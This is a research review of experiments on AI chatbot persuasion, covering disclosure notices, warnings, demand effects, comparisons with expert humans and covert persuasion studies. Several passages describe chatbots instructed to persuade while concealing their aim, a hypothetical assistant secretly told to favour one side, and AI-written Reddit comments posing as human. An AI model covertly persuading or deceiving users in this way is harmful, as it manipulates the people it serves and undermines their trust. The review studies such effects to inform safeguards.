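Early agreement could still distort an AI persuasion study that discloses the chatbot's aim and position before the first rating. Suppose a participant's usual rating is 50. She reads in the consent form that an expert AI will argue for the policy, gives a first rating of 55, and ends on 60. The measured change is 5 points, although her rating has risen 10 points from its usual level. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the first rating before the disclosure, as the experiments below did, or by comparing final ratings with those of a control group.

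### One chatbot, three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific in the last week of July 2026, with quotas for sex, age and party. They borrowed most of their procedure from Hackenburg and colleagues, including the three-item opinion scale and the most effective persuasion prompt, which instructs the model to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. They used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policy positions chosen because they had produced relatively large effects in the earlier study. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation and could continue for up to six.

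Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The three groups differed only in what they read about the chatbot:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the point throughout the conversation.
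- The third group saw the same card with more information. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and told them that it also had instructions not to mention this. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions and listed the means it would use, such as data and expert opinions. The banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

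The server that ran the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the model could not adapt its arguments to the notice.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label plus intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-to-post change, 0–100 scale | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that the partner was an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Persuasion knowledge, 1–7 scale | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
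| Counterarguing, 1–7 scale | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The figures for persuasion knowledge and counterarguing are estimates for a participant who started at 50 on the opinion scale. The last row comes from a search of the transcripts for phrases such as "not convinced".

After adjustment for starting opinions and the policy issue, the intent notice reduced opinion change by 6.83 points (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), or 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the AI label. This is less than the average reduction of 0.38 in the older experiments, but opinions had moved by only about half a standard deviation without the notice, so there was less change to reduce.

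Every group had a persuasive conversation, so 12.6, 13.1 and 6.3 are only pre-to-post changes. The notices were randomly assigned, so the 6.83-point difference between them is still causal, but it is less certain that the intent notice halved persuasion. If opinions in every group would have risen by 3 points without any persuasion, the chatbot's effect would be 10.1 points with the AI label and 3.3 with the intent notice, a reduction of two thirds. Such a rise was probably small, since the average participant started near the middle of the scale and the researchers had not selected people for low ratings.

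Dropout doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it was similar in all three groups, at between 6% and 8% from the first opinion rating onwards. People who had read the intent notice also stayed in the conversation slightly longer and wrote 3.4 messages on average, compared with 3.0 in the control group.

### Why the AI label made no difference

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label's effect was too small to matter. A nonsignificant result in an ordinary test wouldn't have shown this, because a small or noisy experiment often misses a real effect. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The test rules out larger differences if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. The estimated difference between the label and no notice was 0.06 points,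 with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the test ruled them out.

A bound of 3.7 points is fairly generous, because a label that removed 29% of the control group's change would still have counted as equivalent to no label. The actual interval is tighter and is consistent with a loss of up to about 16%. Gallegos and colleagues, whose experiment used written messages, could not rule out a loss of 30%.

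However, almost everyone in the control group already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so few could have learned anything from the label. Nearly 30% of the control group remembered an AI label that they had never seen. The label could have reduced the share who believed their partner was human by at most about 2 percentage points. Even if that belief added 6 points to persuasion, roughly what Ballot and colleagues found, the label would have changed the average by about a tenth of a point.

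The experiment therefore shows that labelling an obvious chatbot does not protect people from persuasion. It provides no evidence on whether the same arguments would have persuaded people more if they had thought the chatbot was human.

### What the intent notice changed

Participants who read the intent notice scored 0.71 points higher on persuasion knowledge and 0.49 points higher on counterarguing than those with only the label. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 0–100 scale. Anger hardly changed, with averages below 2 out of 7. Participants seem to have been thinking critically more than resenting a threat to their freedom, which is also how Wood and Quinn interpret the older evidence.

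The order of the questions makes this less conclusive. Participants gave their final opinion before answering the questions about counterarguing and persuasion knowledge, so those whose opinion had not changed might have inferred that they must have been arguing back. The phrases of disagreement in the transcripts avoid that problem, because participants wrote them before the final rating, but only one in ten participants used any of the phrases on the list. Another possible explanation is that participants took the notice as a hint that the researchers wanted them to resist, and kept their ratings steady to comply.

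The control group already scored above the midpoint of the persuasion knowledge scale. These participants had heard that the chat came from a campaign, and many evidently inferred that it was meant to persuade them. Explicit notice still made a large difference, perhaps because it came before the first argument. A participant who realises only in the third round that the chatbot is arguing for one side has already read two rounds without being wary of persuasion.

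The notice revealed both the chatbot's aim and its orders to hide that aim, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 6.83-point drop. Learning the aim might have been enough. Or participants may have reacted to the orders to hide it, which would make almost any partner seem less trustworthy. They did report feeling slightly more deceived, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. A company that openly described its chatbot as a campaigner, and did not tell it to conceal anything, might see a smaller drop.

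The result does not depend on one or two unusual topics. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided the 60 issues into a more and a less persuadable half, the notice reduced the change by 7.6 points in the more persuadable half and 6.2 points in the other, compared with no notice. They also report that the notice reduced the effect on all 60 issues, but this is weaker evidence. Only about 25 people discussed each issue, so they used a statistical model that pulls every issue's estimate towards the overall average.

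### A warning about AI in general

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned participants that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present information selectively, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning did not accuse the participant's own chatbot of any of this. The paper is a September 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

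The two studies included 3,208 Americans from CloudResearch Connect. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four opinion questions and a choice between two charities, one that fights gentrification and one that promotes zoning reform. The warning reduced the change by 1.81 points (0.74 to 2.89).

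In the second study, 1,216 participants each discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, but the interval just included zero, running from a reduction of 6.51 to an increase of 0.04. Another group read the same warning and also learned which side their chatbot was instructed to argue for. The reduction in this group was 3.50 points, and the interval just excluded zero (0.06 to 6.93). On its own, the second study leaves real doubt about whether either warning worked.

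Orchinik and Rand pooled the two studies and found an average reduction of 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). They calculated the percentage reduction in each of 32 comparisons, one for each combination of warning and topic or style of argument, and averaged the results. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), only about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 points without a warning.

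A reduction of 2 points removes half of a 4-point change but only a sixth of a 12-point one, so the two kinds of average can easily differ. The figure of a quarter is also unreliable, because the two averages weight the comparisons differently and the 8.42 is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). The chatbots also argued against most participants' starting positions, so some of the 8.42 points will be regression to the mean, which a warning can't reduce. The true percentage could therefore be higher than calculated. Both analyses support the claim that warnings reduce persuasion, but the margins around "by half" should be wider than those published.

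Telling participants which way the chatbot would try to persuade them made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. This is weak evidence that it makes none, because the margin of error on the comparison, calculated from the published test, is about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the warnings themselves. A lack of difference would still make sense, because when an AI argues with people who have just read a warning about manipulative AI, they can work out its direction from its opening message. The older experiments also found that it hardly mattered which details a warning included.

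The general warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI overall. The estimated drop was 0.83 points out of 100, and the data are compatible with a drop of up to 2.35. Participants may have treated the warning as information about that one conversation rather than a reason to distrust every chatbot.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a longer lesson. They had 274 Americans either watch a video on the history of AI or play through a tutorial in which they took the role of a language model in training. The tutorial included examples of how models use emotional appeals and personalisation to persuade. Participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, so if half of the video group had given in, about 37%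 of the tutorial group would have. The result was only just significant (p = .045), but it rests entirely on participants' choices, which are harder to adjust casually than the opinion ratings that the other experiments wholly or mainly relied on.

### The same model, two scores

Psychologists have long known that warning participants about a persuasive message affects how much their attitudes change. Wood and Quinn observe that laboratory researchers typically don't give this warning, partly because they want as much attitude change as possible. An AI developer that wanted to show its model was harmless would have an incentive to warn participants.

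Suppose two laboratories evaluate chatbots with the same issues, scale and type of participant. Laboratory A tells participants that they will talk with an AI. Laboratory B also tells them that the AI has instructions to change their opinion, and quotes the instructions. The first row below uses the results of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and the second shows a hypothetical model that is 40% more persuasive than the one in the first row under either notice.

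| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Newer model | 18.3 | 8.8 |

If A publishes a score of 13.1 for the older model and B publishes 8.8 for the newer one, readers will conclude that AI has become a third less persuasive. If a safety policy required extra precautions for any model that moved people by more than 10 points, both models would need them by A's scores and neither would by B's.

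Comparisons between models within one laboratory are more reliable, provided that the notice reduces both models' persuasive effects by a similar percentage. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the percentage reduction across topics and styles of argument, which is mildly encouraging. But many of their comparisons involved only a few dozen people per group, so they could have missed substantial variation.

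The gap of about 7 points is probably near the upper end of what different consent forms could produce, because a sentence halfway down a consent form will reach fewer people than the notices in the three-notice experiment did. Participants in that experiment saw a prominent card just before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 79.1% of the intent group remembered the disclosure. The researchers estimate that the reduction was 8.57 points among people who took in the notice.

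The position of the warning also matters. In a typical AI persuasion study, background questions separate the consent form from the chatbot. In three of the older experiments, participants likewise filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and waited several minutes for the message. Wood and Quinn found that warnings had almost no effect on average in those experiments. But on topics that mattered to participants, a gap of two to ten minutes between warning and message increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations compared with no gap. It is hard to predict whether the delay in a given survey would weaken or strengthen the warning, so it is hard to correct a published score for its consent wording.

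Researchers can make scores easier to compare by publishing exactly what participants read about the chatbot and when they read it, and by asking them at the end what they remember about it. A more expensive solution is to randomise which participants see the notice in every evaluation. Each model would then have one score from participants who were warned and one from participants who were not.

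### Which notice resembles which real situation

Which of the two scores is relevant depends on what the chatbot's audience would know outside the study.

A party's openly labelled chatbot is closest to the group with only the AI label, because visitors know that it is an AI and belongs to a campaign but do not see its instructions. The relevant figure is therefore 13.1 points, although it comes from issues on which people are easy to move. The 6.3-point figure would apply if the law required campaigns to reveal their chatbots' instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending the approach of Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which makes political advertisers identify their adverts and name the sponsor but does not cover chatbots. Even with that disclosure, the effect per person contacted would probably be lower than 6.3 points, because voters who read the notice can close the window, whereas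 participants had to complete two rounds to continue the survey.

All three groups had heard about the campaign, and almost everyone knew that the partner was an AI, so none of the groups represents a concealed campaign. Because every group heard about the campaign, we can't tell how much mentioning it reduced persuasion. In the earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where nobody mentioned a campaign, the selected issues had produced effects of between 10.1 and 21.3 points. The control group's 12.6 falls within that range, but the newer study used a different model and measured only pre-to-post change, so we can't use this comparison to determine the effect of mentioning a campaign.

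A trusted assistant is even harder to imitate in a study. Suppose someone who uses a chatbot every day for work asks it whether rent controls are a good idea. She started the conversation and has no reason to expect persuasion. If the chatbot's company had instructed it to favour one side, she would be less prepared than anyone in the control group, and months of useful answers might make her less inclined to check. A study that doesn't warn participants is closer to her situation than one that does, but it probably understates the effect because participants have no history with the chatbot. Shopping experiments with sponsored recommendations come closer to this case.

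Orchinik and Rand's warning might be the most practical one for assistants, since a company could show it without admitting to anything. But in both of their studies, participants saw it immediately before talking to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. If it appeared above every conversation, people would have good reason to stop reading it, because most conversations would contain no persuasion.

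### Whether repeated warnings would still work

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their notice might become less effective as people get used to it. None of the experiments here tested this. Each showed its warning for a single conversation, and Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning.

The effect of a warning may well fade as people get used to it. Cookie notices and terms of service have taught people to click through notices without reading them. And on the persuasion knowledge model, a disclosure works by telling people something they hadn't realised, which a warning shown in every conversation stops doing. But people could remember the lesson after they stop reading the notice. Someone who has learned to spot a one-sided list of statistics may keep spotting it without a warning. A study would then find that the notice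 no longer made a difference, because unwarned people had become equally resistant.

The older literature contains a hint of such learning. In the meta-analysis, more recent experiments found more resistance after a warning than earlier ones did, which could mean that people had become warier over the decades. But the trend appeared only in opinions measured after the message, and much of it may come from two 1992 experiments that found by far the strongest resistance. Both used topics that mattered to half of their participants, so the trend may reflect differences between the experiments rather than a change in the public.

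Paid participants who return for another persuasion study have already received a warning of sorts in the previous study's debrief. Hackenburg and colleagues had many returning participants. Comparing the persuasive effect on them with the effect on first-time participants would give an early indication of whether a warning still reduces persuasion weeks later, although people who choose to return may differ from those who don't.

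## Knowing that one is in a study

Study awareness is participants' knowledge that they are taking part in research and being observed. Even first-time participants have it, since they have signed a consent form and answer every question knowing that someone will look at the result. Participants who return for a second persuasion study also know that chatbots may try to change their minds and that researchers will compare their answers from before and after the conversation.

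### How being observed could change the result

The best-known worry is that participants try to help the researcher. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people want to be "good subjects". *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) summarises his view that participants look for clues to the hypothesis in the recruitment material, the tasks and the researcher's manner, then behave in whatever way seems to confirm it. In a persuasion study, the obvious way to help is to report a change of mind, which makes the measured effect too large.

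Other participants care more about how they come across. Someone who wants to look open-minded may concede a few points to a well-argued case, while someone who wants to look consistent will repeat their earlier rating. Experienced participants know that psychologists sometimes deceive people, so they may suspect that a surprising statistic is part of a trick. Mummolo and Peterson cite several studies that found smaller effects among experienced participants, which fits suspicion or indifference better than eagerness to please.

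Knowing they are in a study can also make people genuinely easier to persuade. They may read more carefully than they would on their phones because they worry that the researchers will refuse to pay for careless work. They may also trust the chatbot if the consent form names a university or a public body, since they can reasonably assume that an ethics committee would not have approved a chatbot that lies.

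| Possible reaction to being studied | Measured effect, compared with a covert campaign | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the researcher | Too large | The answer only |
| Looking open-minded | Too large | The answer only |
| Looking consistent | Too small | The answer only |
| Guarding against a suspected trick | Too small | The opinion |
| Reading with unusual care | Too large if the arguments are good, too small if they are weak | The opinion |
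| Trusting the chatbot because of who runs the study | Too large | The opinion |

The difference in the last column determines what a test for demand effects can detect. These tests are designed to detect participants who move the slider out of politeness but keep their old opinion. They can't detect participants who accept a false statistic because a university seems to vouch for it, since those participants have really changed their minds, even if they would have been more sceptical elsewhere.

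There is little direct evidence on borrowed trust. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders described below, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). Participants may have been unable to spot the errors, or the setting may have made them less suspicious. Researchers could test whether the setting matters by randomly varying which organisation the consent form names.

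### Telling participants the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether participants who know a study's hypothesis try to help confirm it. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. They recruited participants through the survey company Qualtrics and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. In one experiment, participants chose which of two news items they would rather read. The hypothesis was that people prefer an outlet friendly to their own party.

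Before the choice, some participants read only neutral instructions, some got a hint that the study was about news outlets, and some read the full hypothesis. In another version, the researchers told one group to expect the usual result and another to expect the opposite, giving each a plausible reason. Knowing the hypothesis did not increase the difference between the experiment's treatment and control groups, although it should have if participants like to help. The only borderline result was in the opposite direction, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment.

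Mummolo and Peterson then offered a $0.25 bonus to participants whose answers supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against democracies, and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among Qualtrics participants. The researchers conclude that people are mostly unable to produce demand effects, even when they have a reason to.

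The null results are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because few participants learned the hypothesis from being told it. Without any information about the hypothesis, 33% picked the right one from a list of six or seven. Stating it outright raised that share by 14 points in one MTurk experiment and 19 in another. Even if everyone who learned the hypothesis this way had shown an effect 10 points larger, the average effect would have risen by less than 2 points. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses this objection and attributes it to Sood.

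Three preregistered experiments on Prolific partly answer this question. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that participants who received information about the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the study was testing, but their behaviour, judgements and attitudes stayed the same. One of the experiments tested a way of changing attitudes towards groups, which is closer to persuasion than choosing between news items is.

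Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how large an effect of demand they could have missed. Participants who had worked out the first experiment's hypothesis on their own showed an effect 6 points larger in the second. The difference was not statistically significant and might not be due to demand. But these people made up 38% of that sample, so if demand caused all 6 points, it would inflate the average effect by about 2.3 points, or about a quarter of the 9.4-point average in the experiment with 19 language models.

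### Creating demand in order to bound it

Economists have developed a method for estimating how large the demand effect could be. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) pushed some participants to give higher answers and others to give lower ones. They assume that the push is at least as strong as any hidden pressure in the original study, and that people on average go along with it. If both assumptions hold, the average answer participants would give without any pressure lies between the averages of the two groups.

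An invented persuasion study shows how this works. Suppose that the chatbot group ends on 60 and the control group on 50. With a push upwards the two groups give 62 and 51, and with a push downwards 58 and 49. The true effect $\tau$ is smallest if the chatbot group was inflating its answers and the control group was deflating them, and largest in the reverse case:

$$58 - 51 \le \tau \le 62 - 49.$$

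The ordinary estimate of 10 points could therefore be off by 3 in either direction, but demand could not have created the whole effect.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. For the weak push, the researchers said they expected participants to give, work or invest more (or less) than they normally would. The average gap between participants pushed up and those pushed down was 0.13 standard deviations. For the strong push, the researchers told participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher (or lower) amount. The gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations, which shows that people oblige researchers when the request is clear enough.

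One standard deviation on the 0–100 opinion scale in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment was about 27 points, so the weak push would correspond to a gap of about 3.5 points and the strong push to about 16. If the pressure in AI persuasion studies is no stronger than the weak push, demand could account for at most a little over a third of the 9.4-point average effect. If it is as strong as the strong push, the request for a favour, demand could account for all of it. These figures assume that policy opinions respond to pressure as much as answers in the economic tasks did, which may not be true.

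*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports a harsher test, in which researchers applied the strong push in opposite directions to the two groups they were comparing. In samples from a laboratory, Prolific and MTurk, the opposing pushes never eliminated or reversed a real difference between the groups. In the larger online samples, they sometimes created a difference where there should have been none. In a 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design normally deals with it.

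### Why a conversation may be different

Participants in most survey experiments would find it hard to help the researchers even if they wanted to. They see one version of a text, don't know what the other group saw, and have to guess both the hypothesis and which answer would support it. In a persuasion study, participants can tell from their partner's arguments which answer the researchers want, and those who would like to help only have to move the slider towards it. Participants' inability to work out the wanted answer protected Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, but it probably doesn't protect persuasion studies.

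AI persuasion studies often screen out careless participants before the conversation, so inattention also offers less protection against participants guessing the study's aim. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reported some evidence in a 2017 draft that attentive people responded more strongly to the researchers' push. The participants who read the chatbot's arguments most closely may also be the ones who notice what the researchers hope to find.

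Conversation with a chatbot may also bring back social pressure that online surveys had removed. Theories of demand effects treat automated studies as the least likely to produce them, because no researcher is present to drop hints or show disappointment. But participants may be more reluctant to disappoint a chatbot that has been polite and attentive for ten minutes than a web form, even if they know that it is software.

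Asking the same question twice might add to the problem, but there is little evidence on this. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found in 2021 that repeated questions did not distort experimental results, and recommended them whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. The direction of any bias is also uncertain, because asking twice could make people want to look consistent, which would reduce the measured effect.

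Researchers could apply the bounding method to a chatbot study. Just before the second rating, they would tell a random half of the participants that the researchers expect ratings to rise, and the other half that the researchers expect ratings to fall. A gap of 2 points between the halves would suggest that demand explains little of a 9-point effect, while a gap of 15 points would leave open how much of the effect demand explains.

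### AI against expert humans

A different check is to compare persuaders who put participants under similar pressure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest such comparison, with four preregistered experiments run on Prolific between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants afterwards which they thought it was, because most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations.

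The first three experiments used much the same procedure as the earlier study with 19 models, but with only ten UK policy positions and longer conversations (median 14 minutes). The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to rely on information.

The human persuaders were ordinary Prolific workers, talented amateurs, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 87 amateurs had qualified through a tournament among 1,154 workers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the ordinary workers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

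| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the AI to human speed and length closed the gap between it and the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

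Dropout differed slightly between conditions in the first two experiments, but the AI stayed ahead even under worst-case assumptions about the people who left.

These comparisons limit how much of the AI's effect can be simple politeness. Participants had much the same clues about what the researchers wanted whether they met a human or an AI persuader. If those clues alone added a fixed number of points, they would have added them for the Prolific workers too, whose total effect was 4.7 points. Politeness of this kind can therefore hardly exceed 4.7 points, unless the workers' arguments put people off. In the earlier experiment with 19 models, the smallest model moved people by only 1.2 points under a similar procedure, which suggests an even lower limit, although that model may have argued too poorly for participants to guess its purpose.

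Demand effects could also grow with the quality of the arguments. Someone who has just read 37 factual claims and has no reply may feel that the researchers expect her to agree, and raise her rating without being persuaded. Comparing persuaders can't separate this from persuasion, since both would produce larger effects for the partner that offers more arguments.

### What remained after ten months

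In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to answer the questions again. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 (roughly 69%) did so. The median gap since the conversation was ten months, and the shortest was about five. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
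| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that demand, where participants say what they think researchers want to hear, can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a good argument against the claim that the whole effect was demand, because politeness towards a researcher gives participants no reason to hold a slightly different view of a policy most of a year later.

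It does not show how much of the initial 12.9-point effect came from demand effects. The table shows how that effect would divide between demand and real persuasion if demand had disappeared completely by the follow-up and some fixed share of the real persuasion had survived.

| Share of real persuasion that survived | Real persuasion at first | Demand at first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 11.0 |
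| 50% | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 25% | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 15% | 12.7 | 0.2 |

All four rows fit the follow-up equally well. To choose between them, we would need to know how quickly real persuasion fades. We can't learn this from other AI persuasion studies, because their immediate effects may also be partly due to demand. The first row is implausible because people forget most of what they read in a single conversation, but that is no reason to prefer the last row to the third.

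Some demand effects could have survived at the follow-up. The same researchers asked the same questions, and participants had discussed about four issues each on average, so a participant who remembered the conversation could have tried to please them again or repeated her last rating to look consistent. The AI's lasting lead over humans is therefore better evidence than the 1.9 points alone. A general wish to please or to look consistent would also have affected participants who had talked to humans, yet the humans' effect had fallen to almost nothing. Still, participants may have remembered the AI's arguments better and so known more clearly which answer would look consistent.

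### A follow-up in disguise

Researchers can weaken these motives by hiding the link between the two surveys. Walter (2025) did this in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, an experiment for the German research institute ZEW. In December 2024, 811 Americans from Prolific rated how far the US should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which stood for the current level of support. GPT-4o then tried to move the others towards that midpoint, while a control group discussed Ukraine with a neutral version of the chatbot.

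The persuasive chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 scale points more than the neutral one did. The neutral chatbot was told to leave participants more confident in their opinions, which might have pushed the control group away from the midpoint and exaggerated the difference. There is little sign of this, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group did not change.

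About a month later, Walter contacted the participants from a different researcher account on Prolific. The new survey had a different header, layout and colours, and extra questions to conceal its purpose. Of the original participants, 70.1% took part, and the chatbot's effect was still statistically significant.

If the disguise worked, these people had no reason to please the first researcher and nothing to remind them of their earlier answers. This rules out an explanation that is still possible for the ten-month follow-up of the contest. But the participants still knew they were in a study, and some may have recognised the question about Ukraine, which Walter repeated word for word. A disguise also doesn't solve the problem in the table above, because when an effect shrinks after a month, the part that was lost may have been real persuasion, demand effects or both.

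A better design would assign half the participants to a disguised follow-up and half to an open one. If the effect were larger in the open version, the difference would estimate the demand effect that remains at the second survey.

### Actions that cost something

Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort, so even a slight wish to please the researcher can affect the answer. People should be less willing to give away money or personal details to support a researcher's hypothesis. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, therefore measured what participants did as well as what they thought. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults on Prolific.

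Participants talked with an AI instructed to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed something neutral. Participants who then said they wanted to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

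The conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation £0.08 more of their study bonus, or 4.9% of it. The AI raised donations more in the contest with professional canvassers. There it increased gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while the canvassers increased them by 7 pence.

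These results make it unlikely that AI persuasion is only a matter of participants giving polite ratings, but they don't rule out demand effects. The request to sign comes inside the survey, straight after a conversation about signing, so the researchers' interest is even more obvious than in an opinion study. The researchers also asked only for an email address and part of a bonus they had just provided. Finally, participants may have trusted the petition website because a research survey sent them there, when they would have ignored the same link in a message from a stranger.

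Economic experiments also suggest that a small cost will stop some people, but not all, from obliging the researcher. In their 2017 draft, de Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that people responded less to the researchers' prompting when real money was at stake than when the choice was hypothetical. They estimated that participants valued pleasing the researcher as much as a 20% increase in pay for a simple task.

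In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, which also bears on demand effects. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

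If some conversations had made participants more eager to please, those conversations should have had larger effects on both attitudes and behaviour. The lack of a clear correlation between the two is a reason to doubt that demand explains the differences between strategies. But a wish to please that was equally strong in every conversation could still have raised all the effects without producing a correlation. With only 15 and eight data points, the correlations are also very imprecise. They are compatible with true values of up to about 0.55 and 0.8, so it is too early to conclude that effects on attitudes and behaviour are unrelated.

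In the follow-up to the contest with canvassers, about four and a half months after the conversation, participants received a new £1 bonus and a second chance to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of the bonus they gave. We would expect this result if the first donations were partly a response to being asked in front of researchers, but also if the appeal worked and then wore off, as fundraising appeals often do.

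Walter offered participants an action that was less prompted and less obviously linked to the experiment. At the end of the survey, they could copy a ready-made message about Ukraine and follow a link to contact their representative in Congress. Very few did so, too few to show a significant difference between the persuasive and the neutral chatbot.

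## Experiments on people who did not know they were being persuaded

Participants who consent to a persuasion study can often tell from a chatbot's arguments what the researchers hope to see. In a few experiments, researchers hid the attempt to persuade more thoroughly, and the results varied widely. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks changed the answer of about one person in a hundred. In a shopping experiment, 61% of participants chose a book that a chatbot had been secretly instructed to promote, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

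### What each experiment hid

Persuasion is covert when nobody has told the targets that someone is trying to influence them. Whoever runs it may also hide that the persuader is an AI, and a researcher can hide that a study is taking place.

Some researchers tell participants they are in a study but hide its aim. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this with a shopping assistant (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026), and Kalla did it with a general-purpose chatbot (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues, in their contest between AI and human persuaders, left participants to guess whether their partner was an AI. For *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers at the University of Zurich hid the study itself, posting AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit from accounts that passed for human.

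| Experiment | The persuader is an AI | It aims to persuade | There is a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books | Known | Hidden | Known |
| Eight weeks of quiet argument | Known | Hidden | Presumably known |
| AI against expert humans | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Known |
| Comments on Reddit | Hidden | Known from the forum's rules | Hidden |

None of these experiments hides all three, as a real covert campaign would. The Reddit experiment comes closest, but its targets had posted their opinions on a forum where people go to have their minds changed.

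### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The quiet arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question about the policy with two possible answers. These percentages are shares of people who change sides, so we can't compare them with points on the 0–100 scale. If answers were as spread out as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the effects on that scale would be about 0.9 points for the quiet arguments and about 9.7 for the open conversation.

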